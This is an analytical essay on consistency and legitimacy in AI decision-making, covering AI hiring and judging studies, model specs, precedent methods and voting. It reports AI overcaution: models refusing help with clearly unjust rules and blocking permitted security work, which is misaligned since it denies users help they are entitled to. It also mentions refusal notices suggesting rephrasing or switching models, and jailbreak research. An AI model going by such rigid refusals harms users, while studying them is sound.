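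Each participant made eight choices between two AI hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias. Consistency was not one of these features. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that a participant would choose a system.

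| Change to the system | Effect on probability of choice |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Having a human make the final decision | +0.272 |
| Offering an appeal to a human | +0.156 |
| Offering a human evaluation from the start | +0.129 |
| Giving a meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Having an independent bias audit | +0.068 |

An effect of 0.156 means that participants chose systems with an appeal about 58% of the time and systems without one about 42%. They valued having a human make the final decision about as much as preventing 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants.

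The value participants placed on an appeal hardly changed as mistakes became more common, which suggests that they did not want appeals only to correct mistakes. Appeals correct more mistakes when the error rate is higher. For example, if 100 qualified people apply and appeals reverse half of the wrongful rejections, they would rescue five people at an error rate of 10% and 15 at 30%. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to treat any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and the results for appeals passed even a stricter limit of 0.03. Participants also did not place more value on an audit, or on a human evaluation from the start, when mistakes were more common.

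The results for human involvement were less clear. Human involvement added 0.285 to the probability of choice at a 10% error rate, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%, so applicants showed no sign of wanting a human more when the AI made more mistakes. They slightly preferred a human who saw the AI's suggestions for every applicant to one who saw only the applicants the AI had let through. That preference did not grow with the error rate either, even though only the first arrangement lets a human accept someone the AI would have rejected.

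This is evidence that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, though other explanations are possible. Applicants may have doubted that a company with an error-prone system would run appeals well, and this lower confidence in appeals could have offset the greater need for them. Some may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The experiment also presented every feature as having no downside, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

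People's willingness to use a system was again a poor guide to whether they thought it was legitimate. On a five-point scale, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and still intended to apply. Applicants need jobs, much as the YouTube creators needed advertising income. A business may likewise agree to the AI arbitrator because it costs less, without endorsing it.

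It is hard to predict how a promise of consistency would have performed. Like a bias audit, it concerns how a system treats many people and gives an individual nothing to use after a rejection. It might have attracted little support from people considering only their own application. But it might have mattered much more to an applicant who had just seen an employer reject them and accept someone with the same qualifications.

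### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

All these experiments measure what people think of a procedure. A decision-maker has deserved legitimacy if it is actually entitled to decide and people ought to accept its decisions. Philosophers disagree about what gives a decision-maker that entitlement, but opinion surveys alone cannot establish it. If a court replaced a thorough review with a token one, its public rating might not change, but defendants would lose a protection.

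People can also judge an algorithm too harshly. It might make fewer mistakes than the judges it replaced and apply the same rule to everyone, yet still seem less fair. Participants in the 2022 study marked down an algorithm that the researchers had described as highly accurate. They may have had good reason to doubt that description, since organisations often exaggerate what their software can do, but the same doubt would also count against a system that was as accurate as described.

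Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that organisations could exploit their findings. A court might raise its fairness ratings by holding long hearings that never affected the outcome, or by giving soothing but untrue explanations. Someone designing an AI arbitrator therefore needs to check that the voice, explanation and correction it offers are real.

The association could test whether its process gives parties a real voice by rerunning finished cases several times with the parties' comments and several times without them. If the draft awards were the same either way, the comments did not influence the drafts, though they might still have influenced the human arbitrator.

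Testing the review is harder, because the share of drafts that arbitrators revise is ambiguous. If they change 2% of the drafts, the tool may be excellent or the arbitrators may be careless. A better test would be to plant serious errors in some practice drafts and count how many the arbitrators find. If ten of 100 drafts contained a planted error, an arbitrator who revised ten drafts could have caught all the errors or none, and the association could check which. It could also have some arbitrators decide a file before seeing the draft, while others saw the draft first. If the second group agreed with the draft much more often, the draft would be influencing their decisions.

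Consent gives the AI arbitrator a claim to legitimacy that does not depend on such tests or on public opinion. Two construction firms that understand the process and choose it freely have given each other a reason to accept the award. That reason is weaker if they agreed because they believed a person would judge their dispute, but the person only signed the AI's draft.

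## Can a decision-maker be too consistent?

Suppose Omar's ten-year-old daughter asks the chatbot how much paracetamol she can take, and it gives her the adult dose because it gives everyone the adult dose. Ruth got the same answer, but that dose could harm Omar's daughter. Treating like cases alike does not require treating a child as an adult, yet a test that only counts matching answers would give this chatbot a perfect score.

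Uniformity also makes mistakes harder to notice. If a hundred pharmacists each get a different tenth of questions wrong, a customer can usually catch a mistake by asking a second pharmacist. A chatbot that gets the same tenth wrong for everybody is wrong equally often, but asking it again produces the same wrong answer.

Most of the evidence on excessive consistency comes from comparing language models with human judges and from testing how models handle requests to break rules. This evidence covers how decision-makers behave but not how people feel about their decisions.

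### Models and judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials came from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departed from it.

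Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge by rewording their instructions, but failed.

They then compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges in *Silicon Formalism*. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The judges and the model had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The researchers told some to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule settles the question, and others in South Dakota, where a looser standard gives the judge more discretion. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

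GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges followed it in 52% of cases. There were only two states to choose between, so a coin toss would have matched the law about half the time.

Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a morally or socially bad result. They do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and reason that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students make better judges than professionals. This second argument is weak. Professionals are better than students at many things, but they could still have picked up a bad habit that students lack.

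The claim that departures are a strength fits the war crimes experiment better than the accident experiment. In the war crimes case, the judges' decisions at least followed a feature of the case. In the accident case, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge applying a loose standard may be using discretion the law allows. If that explained most of the errors, judges should have followed the law much more often under Wyoming's fixed rule. They followed it somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 61 judges are too few to rule out a real difference. Some errors were plain mistakes about the facts or the law, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

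### Discretion that nobody states

A judge who can bend a rule out of mercy can also bend it out of prejudice. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* excerpts a Washington Post column observing that judges swayed by legally irrelevant factors may be showing either fallibility or superior wisdom. The war crimes experiment cannot distinguish the two. People often sympathise more easily with someone who resembles them, so a judge who is more lenient with sympathetic defendants may unintentionally favour those of a particular class or race.

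The danger is greatest when the judge does not state the real reason. Suppose a judge spares a defendant out of sympathy but writes an opinion that cites only precedent. The prosecutor cannot argue that the sympathy was misplaced, and the next defendant with an equally sad history cannot ask for the same mercy. If the judge had written that the defendant acted under threat of death, the prosecutor could dispute that reason, later defendants could invoke it, and other courts could apply the exception to everyone threatened in the same way. A stated exception is therefore compatible with consistency, because it becomes a new criterion for deciding which cases are alike.

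Posner described a gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they actually reach them, and said that models learn only the public justifications. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But people can argue usefully about a judge's decision only if they know what it was based on. Posner made a similar complaint about AI, whose stated reasons may not be the actual basis for its decisions.

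Researchers can also give a model more discretion than Posner and Saran managed to. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people weighed the two against each other. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

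So the models could set a rule aside, but they seemed unable to give each consideration the right weight. A court using such a model would have to choose between an instruction that produces harsh results in unusual cases and one that makes the law nearly irrelevant.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. GPT-4.1 did change about a fifth of its verdicts when Yorke reran them, but it was comparing answers that were often about equally good, whereas a legal rule usually points to one result. Models may be rigid where a rule gives a clear answer and erratic where it doesn't, which is nearly the opposite of what someone asking for both mercy and equal treatment would want.

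### Does consistency make AI judges less acceptable?

Zhang and Xu (2025) argue in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* that the consistency of language models makes people reluctant to use them in court. They say consistency is welcome in technical work such as searching documents, where the rules are clear and someone can check the result, but that in decisions that depend on values, it becomes mechanical and prevents the judge from responding to the particular case. They call the gap between technical consistency and social acceptance the "consistency-acceptability divergence".

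Their evidence is a compilation of surveys. In one, 79% of lawyers used language models, mostly for tasks such as research. In another, 96% of legal professionals thought that letting AI represent clients in court would go too far. In a third, only 9% of US judges thought courts should use the technology.

These figures show that people accept AI more readily for some legal tasks than for others, but they do not show that consistency is the reason. None of the surveys compared a consistent system with an inconsistent one. Representing a client and searching documents also differ in their stakes, in how easily a lawyer can catch a mistake, and in whether the task is the respondent's own job. Zhang and Xu cite tests in which legal research tools invented material in more than 17% of answers, which is a reason to reject a tool for inaccuracy. One of their low figures, 35%, appears to measure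 trust in the judicial system as a whole, not in AI.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on AI judges, doubts about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to account for more of the fairness gap than doubts about whether an AI judge understood the defendant, which suggests a simpler explanation. Zhang and Xu may still be right about hard cases. Researchers could test this by describing one AI judge that gives the same sentence to everyone convicted of an offence and another that makes exceptions for stated reasons, and asking people which they would accept.

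### Refusing to help with bad rules

Chatbots can be rigid too. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models distinguish good rules from bad ones when a user asks for help in getting round them. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests. In some, which served as a control, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the rest, there was a strong reason not to follow it, of one of four kinds:

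- **Illegitimate authority:** for example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photos that the airline's policy allows.
- **Bad content:** a ban written in 1996 for six-foot satellite dishes now stops people from installing one the size of a laptop.
- **Unfair application:** officials fine one street vendor for having no permit and ignore dozens of others on the same block.
- **Justified exception:** a park forbids vehicles, and a parent wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair.

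Other automated checks removed requests in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the user's plan gave a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. Two human reviewers then approved 98% of a sample of 200. The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4, and had GPT-5.4 classify the responses.

The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules, either by refusing outright or by offering sympathy and general information that did not solve the problem. Some of these requests required knowledge that someone else could use to cause harm, such as how to defeat a security system. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests that required no such knowledge.

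In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, compared with 4.5% of the control cases. This discussion was about as common in responses that declined to help (56.5%) as in those that helped (about 61%, calculated by subtraction). Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that their refusals do not depend on that reasoning.

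That conclusion needs some caution because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with this kind of discussion too often, so the true figure is probably lower. A model that discussed the issue may also have decided that the rule was sound. But since the researchers kept only rules that seemed clearly indefensible, a model that often decided this would be judging badly.

Such a model is consistent because it treats nearly everyone who wants to break a rule the same way. Given one request about a bad rule and one about a good rule, a model with the average rates in this study would decline both about 72% of the time. It would help with the first and decline the second only 24% of the time, about as often as if it decided each request by coin toss. The vendor's case is especially awkward because the user is complaining about unequal enforcement, and the model's even-handed refusal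 helps that unequal enforcement continue.

Making a model more lenient does not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, more than any other configuration, but it also helped with 33.5% of those about good rules. This gap of 24.5 percentage points was only slightly larger than the average gap of 20.3. At the other extreme, five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about bad rules.

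A company could defend the refusals by pointing out that anyone can claim a landlord's rule is discriminatory. This is a good reason for caution when a false story could lead to serious harm, but a weak one in the wheelchair case, where little would go wrong if the parent were lying. The company's rules might also forbid help with any rule-breaking, in which case these aren't false refusals and critics should object to the rules instead.

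### When the rule itself has to change

Some cases need a new criterion because nobody foresaw them. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents an argument that existing law cannot settle three kinds of case. In novel cases, social or technological change produces facts that lawmakers did not anticipate. In imprecise cases, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to determine whether they meet it. In the third kind, the judge has to weigh values that have no common measure. Alston and Lehr infer that no algorithm can replace judgment when people still disagree about the values behind the law. Even if that is too strong, a system that decides such cases by their resemblance to old ones may give answers with little in their favour besides consistency with the past.

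Patient (2011), in *Pitfalls of administering justice in an inconsistent world*, discusses Leventhal's rule that procedures should stay stable over time. Commenting on research about judicial sentencing and terrorism, he identifies three pressures on people who administer justice in turbulent conditions. They may need to adapt a rule to new information, consistency may conflict with their moral convictions or other principles, and different audiences may demand that they interpret the rule more harshly or leniently than before.

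New information is the easiest of these reasons to defend. If a medicines regulator lowered the maximum dose of paracetamol, a chatbot that kept giving the old figure would be consistent but would put its users at risk. Public pressure is a more doubtful reason. After a terrorist attack, frightened citizens may want longer sentences for offences that are no more serious than before, and a judge who gives in to them bases part of the punishment on the date of the trial. A chatbot company faces a similar temptation to tighten its rules after a newspaper story.

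Patient wrote about people who apply rules within an organisation, and his point does not excuse every change. A company can say when and why it changed a rule, and apply the new rule to everyone from that date. Two users who got different answers a week apart could then see that the rule had changed between their requests.

### Differences that a system can justify

Even a fixed rule may require different answers to identically worded requests. Age matters for medicine doses, as it did for Omar's daughter, and for many requests about alcohol or sex. But a chatbot usually has to guess its users' ages or ask for proof, and if it guesses wrong, it may treat an adult like a child.

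The purpose of a service can also justify answering the same request differently. A hospital that builds an app on a language model might let it discuss high doses of morphine with nurses, while the maker of a homework app for children might not. Each app could still treat all its own users alike. Such differences would justify some of the large changes in refusal rates that Weidener and colleagues produced by altering the background instructions, but only where the instructions reflect a real difference in who uses the app or why.

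Computer security is the clearest current example, because defenders and attackers use the same knowledge. Many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AI companies have responded with programmes that give people wider access once they prove who they are.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request vary with the user's level of access. The user asks for working code that exploits a published security flaw, which a defender might need to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 declines for a user with ordinary access but writes the code for a verified defender. When the user then asks to run the attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber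 carries it out.

OpenAI has since reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialised testing. According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityBrief UK, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests with ordinary access and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, so passing the first check made almost no difference for these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. That model also had extra training, so permission does not explain all of the gap.

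At Anthropic, users' level of access explains more of the difference in refusals. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
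|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some activities, such as extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier. Applicants must supply evidence suited to the tier. For example, an individual seeking Defense Access shows a photo ID, while a small testing firm seeking Red Team Access may need a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates.

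Publishing these criteria makes the distinction much easier to defend than an unexplained refusal. But the criteria are substitutes for competence and honesty, which matter more. A skilled tester who works alone cannot get Red Team Access, and neither can a new firm whose staff did the same job elsewhere last year, unless it has other proof such as an industry accreditation. Anthropic can check a registration date but not a motive, so some unfairness may be unavoidable under a rule that treats applicants alike.

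### How a refused user could tell

Suppose two testers at the same company, Ana and Ben, send Claude the same request for attack code, and only Ana gets it. Ben could start by sending the request again. If Claude refused at random half the time, he would have only a 3% chance of being refused five times in a row, so five refusals would suggest a stable cause. They would not rule out chance, because a system that answered only occasionally could easily refuse him that often.

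Even a stable cause may have nothing to do with Ben. On most of Anthropic's business products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a group, and Ben may be in a different group. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers of the developer console, every administrator counts towards a limit on users, and if a company exceeds the limit, all its groups lose access until it is back under the limit. Ben could suddenly lose access because his employer appointed a new administrator. The rule is public and applies to every customer, but the refusal would look arbitrary to Ben until somebody explained it.

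The refusal message can help. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, when Claude blocked a request from Helton, the message named the policy, said the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content, and linked to the application form. He could see from the message that other people might get a different answer and what he would have to do to get one himself. Anthropic approved him a few days later.

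The same message suggested switching to another model if the refusals continued. OpenAI's notice for the exploit request similarly suggests rephrasing if the refusal seems wrong, before it mentions the verification programme. Both suggestions may help someone a filter has blocked by mistake. But they also imply that the decision may depend on the user's wording or choice of model, and neither is a good reason to give one tester the code and deny it to another.

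Even if Ben confirms that he has access and that the tier covers his work, the refusal may have been a mistake. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work while it refines them. Ben could not tell from the refusal alone whether this had happened or whether he had misunderstood a limit. He would need someone at Anthropic to look at the request, or Ana to send it again from his account.

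## What makes AI decisions more consistent, and what does it cost?

A company that wanted to prevent refusals like Ben's could write clearer rules, base new decisions on earlier ones, reduce randomness, or offer degrees of help instead of a yes or no. It could also correct inconsistent decisions afterwards. The tests of these methods measured the decisions made by AI systems, and in one case by people, but not whether anyone found those decisions fairer.

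### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both use them in training. Users and developers cannot override the firmest rules in OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, but they can change most of its defaults, such as tone. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives consistency as one reason for writing so much down. A model rarely knows a user's full situation, and specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts".

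In the October 2025 version of its guidance, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. For example, if Mike and Maria submit identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, both should get the same score. An August 2026 update mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

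OpenAI accepts that framing will sometimes change the answer. Its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. A model should also calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks for it, but refuse if the person says they want to build one. Because OpenAI's rule makes stated intent relevant, the two bomb requests are not similar cases.

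OpenAI also forbids its models to ask about a user's intent when deciding whether to refuse. This gives less advantage to users who lie well, but it also takes away a form of voice, because the chatbot could not ask Omar a question to clear up a suspicion raised by his wording. When two of the firmest rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which makes its decisions more predictable by making it stricter.

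In one example, OpenAI treats a response as a policy for everyone who might send the same message. A man gives his age and family circumstances and asks for help testing his political views. The model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target.

Anthropic generalizes this way of thinking in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values it wants its model, Claude, to have. Since Claude usually cannot check who is writing, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

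This approach favours giving identical messages the same response because they come from the same imagined crowd, but different wordings may come from different crowds. Suppose two in 1,000 people who use Omar's wording intend to harm themselves, and one in 1,000 who use Ruth's do. A cut-off between those rates would answer Ruth but refuse everyone who used Omar's wording, including the 998 in 1,000 who meant no harm. The policy would be consistent by its own standard, but Omar would have reason to complain about where the company set the cut-off.

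Anthropic relies less on detailed rules than OpenAI does. It firmly prohibits Claude from doing a few high-stakes things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise, it explains its reasons and leaves Claude to apply them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to show good judgment in new situations.

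Detailed rules should produce more uniform decisions in the cases they were written for. Broad principles cover more cases but leave a model more room to weigh them differently from one run to the next. Comparing Claude with ChatGPT could not show which approach is more consistent overall, because the companies also use different training methods and safety filters. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on detailed rules and the other on broad principles.

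### Finding contradictions in the rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where written rules don't settle what a model should do. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

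Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. They then had three models judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec, and used the majority verdict.

The judges found fault with all five OpenAI models in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most with one another, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, it may be impossible to follow all the rules at once. For example, when a question has both research uses and dangerous ones, answering may break a safety rule and refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions.

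All five models could also fail because of a shared fault in their training. They all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues read the Model Spec as requiring models to argue any side of a debate on request, so on their reading all five models consistently made the same mistake.

The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers, and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. They agreed on 68% of the answers, compared with the 51% expected if each had found fault at random at those rates. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal a permissible way to push back on a request that went against the user's interests, but Claude 4 Sonnet found that it broke the rule that lets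 users transform their own material.

These scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary requests would produce fewer conflicts. Disagreement between five models also doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent. But a vague rule can cause inconsistency during training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that conflicts between principles are then settled by the people who rate a model's responses and by the training process, and the outcome may differ from one example to the next.

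A stress test gives a company a list of passages to clarify. Clarifying them makes the document longer, and each new exception has its own borderline cases. The company also has to settle questions it might have preferred to leave vague, such as whether its model should write the vaccine essay.

### Following earlier decisions

Courts in many countries deal with gaps in the law by following precedent, and an AI system can do something similar. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, built a method with three steps:

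1. **Retrieval:** software converts the text of each case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Selection:** a person or language model decides whether each retrieved case is a precedent, or differs in some critical way and does not apply. Lawyers call the second option distinguishing a case.
3. **Decision:** the system combines the outcomes of the selected precedents to decide the new case.

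They tested it on deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities and on rating how toxic posts would seem to two groups of people. They compared it with people and models that used written guidelines.

When given precedents, language models matched the recorded decisions 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often in four of the five communities. The 95 human participants improved by 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four. The exception in both tests was AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are unusually lenient in ambiguous cases, which would leave less for precedents to clarify.

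The precedents seemed to help mainly because they were binding. The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly better than those of people who used guidelines. In the fifth group, they were 20 points better. Showing moderators a few examples and letting them decide freely may therefore achieve less than requiring them to follow the cases they consider relevant.

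This experiment measured accuracy, not whether similar cases got the same decision. Binding precedents should help with both, but retrieval depends on the text of a request, so Ruth's and Omar's wordings could bring up different precedents. The method also took more computation. For each decision, the language model considered 15 past cases in separate prompts, whereas applying the guidelines took only one prompt.

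In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to build a set of cases for chatbots. Researchers would gather real questions in a field such as law, and experts would identify the features that should affect the answer. A language model would then generate variations on the questions, and members of the public would judge what the chatbot should do in each one. This could produce precedents for situations that have not come up yet, although somebody would still have to decide whose judgments count when the public disagrees.

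### How one bad precedent spreads

Chen and Zhang treat past decisions as reliable. If a past decision is wrong, a system that follows it will repeat the mistake. If the system also adds its own decisions to the collection, the mistake will become harder to reverse.

Suppose a chatbot finds the three closest past cases and follows the majority. For Omar's question, it finds two mistaken refusals and one correct answer, so it refuses him and stores the refusal. When the next person sends the same question, the chatbot finds Omar's refusal as the closest match, along with at least one of the earlier mistakes, and refuses again. By the time a fourth person asks, the three closest cases are all refusals of that question, so the chatbot no longer retrieves the correct answer, even though it is still in the collection.

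The decisions look increasingly consistent as this happens. An auditor who checked only whether the chatbot followed precedent would find nothing wrong.

Chen and Zhang's system avoided this feedback because it drew on a fixed set of past decisions and did not add its own. A company could instead let a decision become a precedent only after a person reviews it. It should also record which precedents led to each decision, so that when it overrules a precedent, it can find the decisions that relied on it. Both safeguards take staff time, and the first would leave new kinds of requests without precedents for a while.

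### Less randomness and majority votes

The simplest way to reduce variation between reruns is to lower the temperature, which cut flip rates by more than half in Larsen's experiment. But this can make the model always pick the likelier decision. If it would have refused a question 51% of the time, it would then refuse everyone who asks it in those words, and a user it wrongly refuses could no longer get an answer by trying again.

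A company could also run each request several times and give the most common decision. The four paracetamol questions used earlier to illustrate measurement show what this would achieve. Suppose the chatbot's true refusal rates for wordings A to D are 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%. With five runs per request, the chance that most of them are refusals is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

where p is the refusal rate for a single run. This is 0.94 for wording B and 0.06 for wording C.

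| | One run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for A | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal rate for B | 80% | 94% |
| Refusal rate for C | 20% | 6% |
| Refusal rate for D | 0% | 0% |
| Variance from reruns | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Agreement between different wordings | 39% | 35% |

Voting removes about two-thirds of the variation between reruns but takes five times as much computing. It doesn't help Omar, who used wording A and is still refused every time. People who use different wordings get the same decision slightly less often than without voting, because voting moves the results for wording B closer to those for A, and the results for C closer to those for D.

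Voting also strengthens the chatbot's existing tendency. If it wrongly refuses a question 60% of the time, taking the majority of five answers raises that to 68%.

To remove the effect of wording, the company could instead have the chatbot turn every question about the maximum dose into the same four versions, run each once, and take the majority result. Ruth and Omar would then have the same chance of an answer. But the vote would be tied 68% of the time, so the chatbot would refuse 16% of people if it answered after a tie and 84% if it refused after one. The company's rule for ties would therefore largely determine how strict the chatbot is.

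The method also depends on the chatbot recognising which questions are alike. If its standard versions all left out that the patient was ten, Omar's daughter would get the adult dose again.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant differences

Developers can instead build consistency into the model during training. A simple version adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

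total loss = ordinary loss + λ × D(M(x), M(x′))

Here x and x′ are two wordings of one request, M gives the probabilities of the model's possible responses, and D measures how far those probabilities differ. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight consistency gets relative to everything else.

A model that refused everything would incur no penalty for inconsistency, so the ordinary loss has to reward correct decisions. Training also needs pairs of requests that look similar but call for different decisions. Without them, a high λ could teach the model to ignore differences that matter, such as an age or a threat, along with those that don't, such as a spelling mistake.

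Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a related method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They took a plain request and added irrelevant material, such as a hint about which answer the user wanted or a story designed to get round the model's safeguards. They then trained the model to respond as it had to the plain request. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic and harder to jailbreak.

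Unlike a majority vote, this training can reduce the effect of wording without extra computing for each request. But the model learns to match its response to the plain request, including any mistake, so if it wrongly refused the plain version, it would learn to refuse the others too.

### Degrees of help

Safety training used to teach models mainly to comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. This method scores the model's response rather than the user's apparent intent. It penalises responses that break the safety rules, more heavily for serious violations, and rewards other responses for being helpful. A model can earn that reward by answering in general terms, or by declining and suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI reported that the training made its models safer and more helpful, especially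 when the requested information could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

Giving less detail as the danger of a request rises may reduce inconsistency, because small differences in how a model rates requests no longer have to produce opposite decisions. Suppose a chatbot rates the danger of Ruth's question at 49 out of 100 and Omar's at 51. With a cut-off at 50, Ruth gets a full answer and Omar gets none. If the chatbot instead reduced the detail of its answer by 1% for each point of danger, Ruth would get 51% of the detail and Omar 49%.

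Varying the amount of detail could also satisfy the individual fairness condition proposed by Dwork and colleagues without deciding borderline requests partly by chance.

Some requests can't usefully be granted in part. An AI can't give Omar 49% of a single number, so it might give him only general advice while giving Ruth the figure. This would be as inconsistent as before but harder to notice, because people often don't recognise partial compliance as a refusal.

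When models can give partial help, similar requests can also differ in how much help they get. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternative. The judges found that all the answers followed the Model Spec, which had no rule detailed enough to distinguish between them. A company that measured only refusals would record these answers as perfectly consistent.

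### Appeals that reopen similar cases

An appeal normally changes one decision. In the earlier example, a platform wrongly removed 1,000 copies of a joke and restored only the 100 whose authors appealed, which left an 18% chance that it had treated two randomly chosen authors differently. If it had used each successful appeal to search for similar posts, and had found and restored 95% of the other 900, only 45 copies would have stayed offline and the chance would have fallen to about 9%.

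The search could also restore posts that resemble the joke but differ in a relevant way, such as a version that names a real victim. Checking each match by hand would prevent this but cost more. A platform should decide in advance whether it will reopen cases only in the author's favour. YouTube made its decisions on the two horror game videos consistent by restricting both.

Reopening old decisions is less practical elsewhere. A chatbot company could search past conversations for wrongful refusals, but many users would object to the search, and most of the people refused would no longer need the answer. An arbitration award is meant to be final, so a better reading of a contract clause usually helps only later parties.

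People also need evidence to appeal effectively. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes understanding a decision from being able to challenge it. Someone refused a loan may learn that her credit history was too short but have no way to check the assessment or see how similar applicants were treated. Stewart proposes a right to resubmit a case with altered details and see whether the outcome changes. Where appeal reviewers have unlimited discretion, he recommends published standards and systems of precedent.

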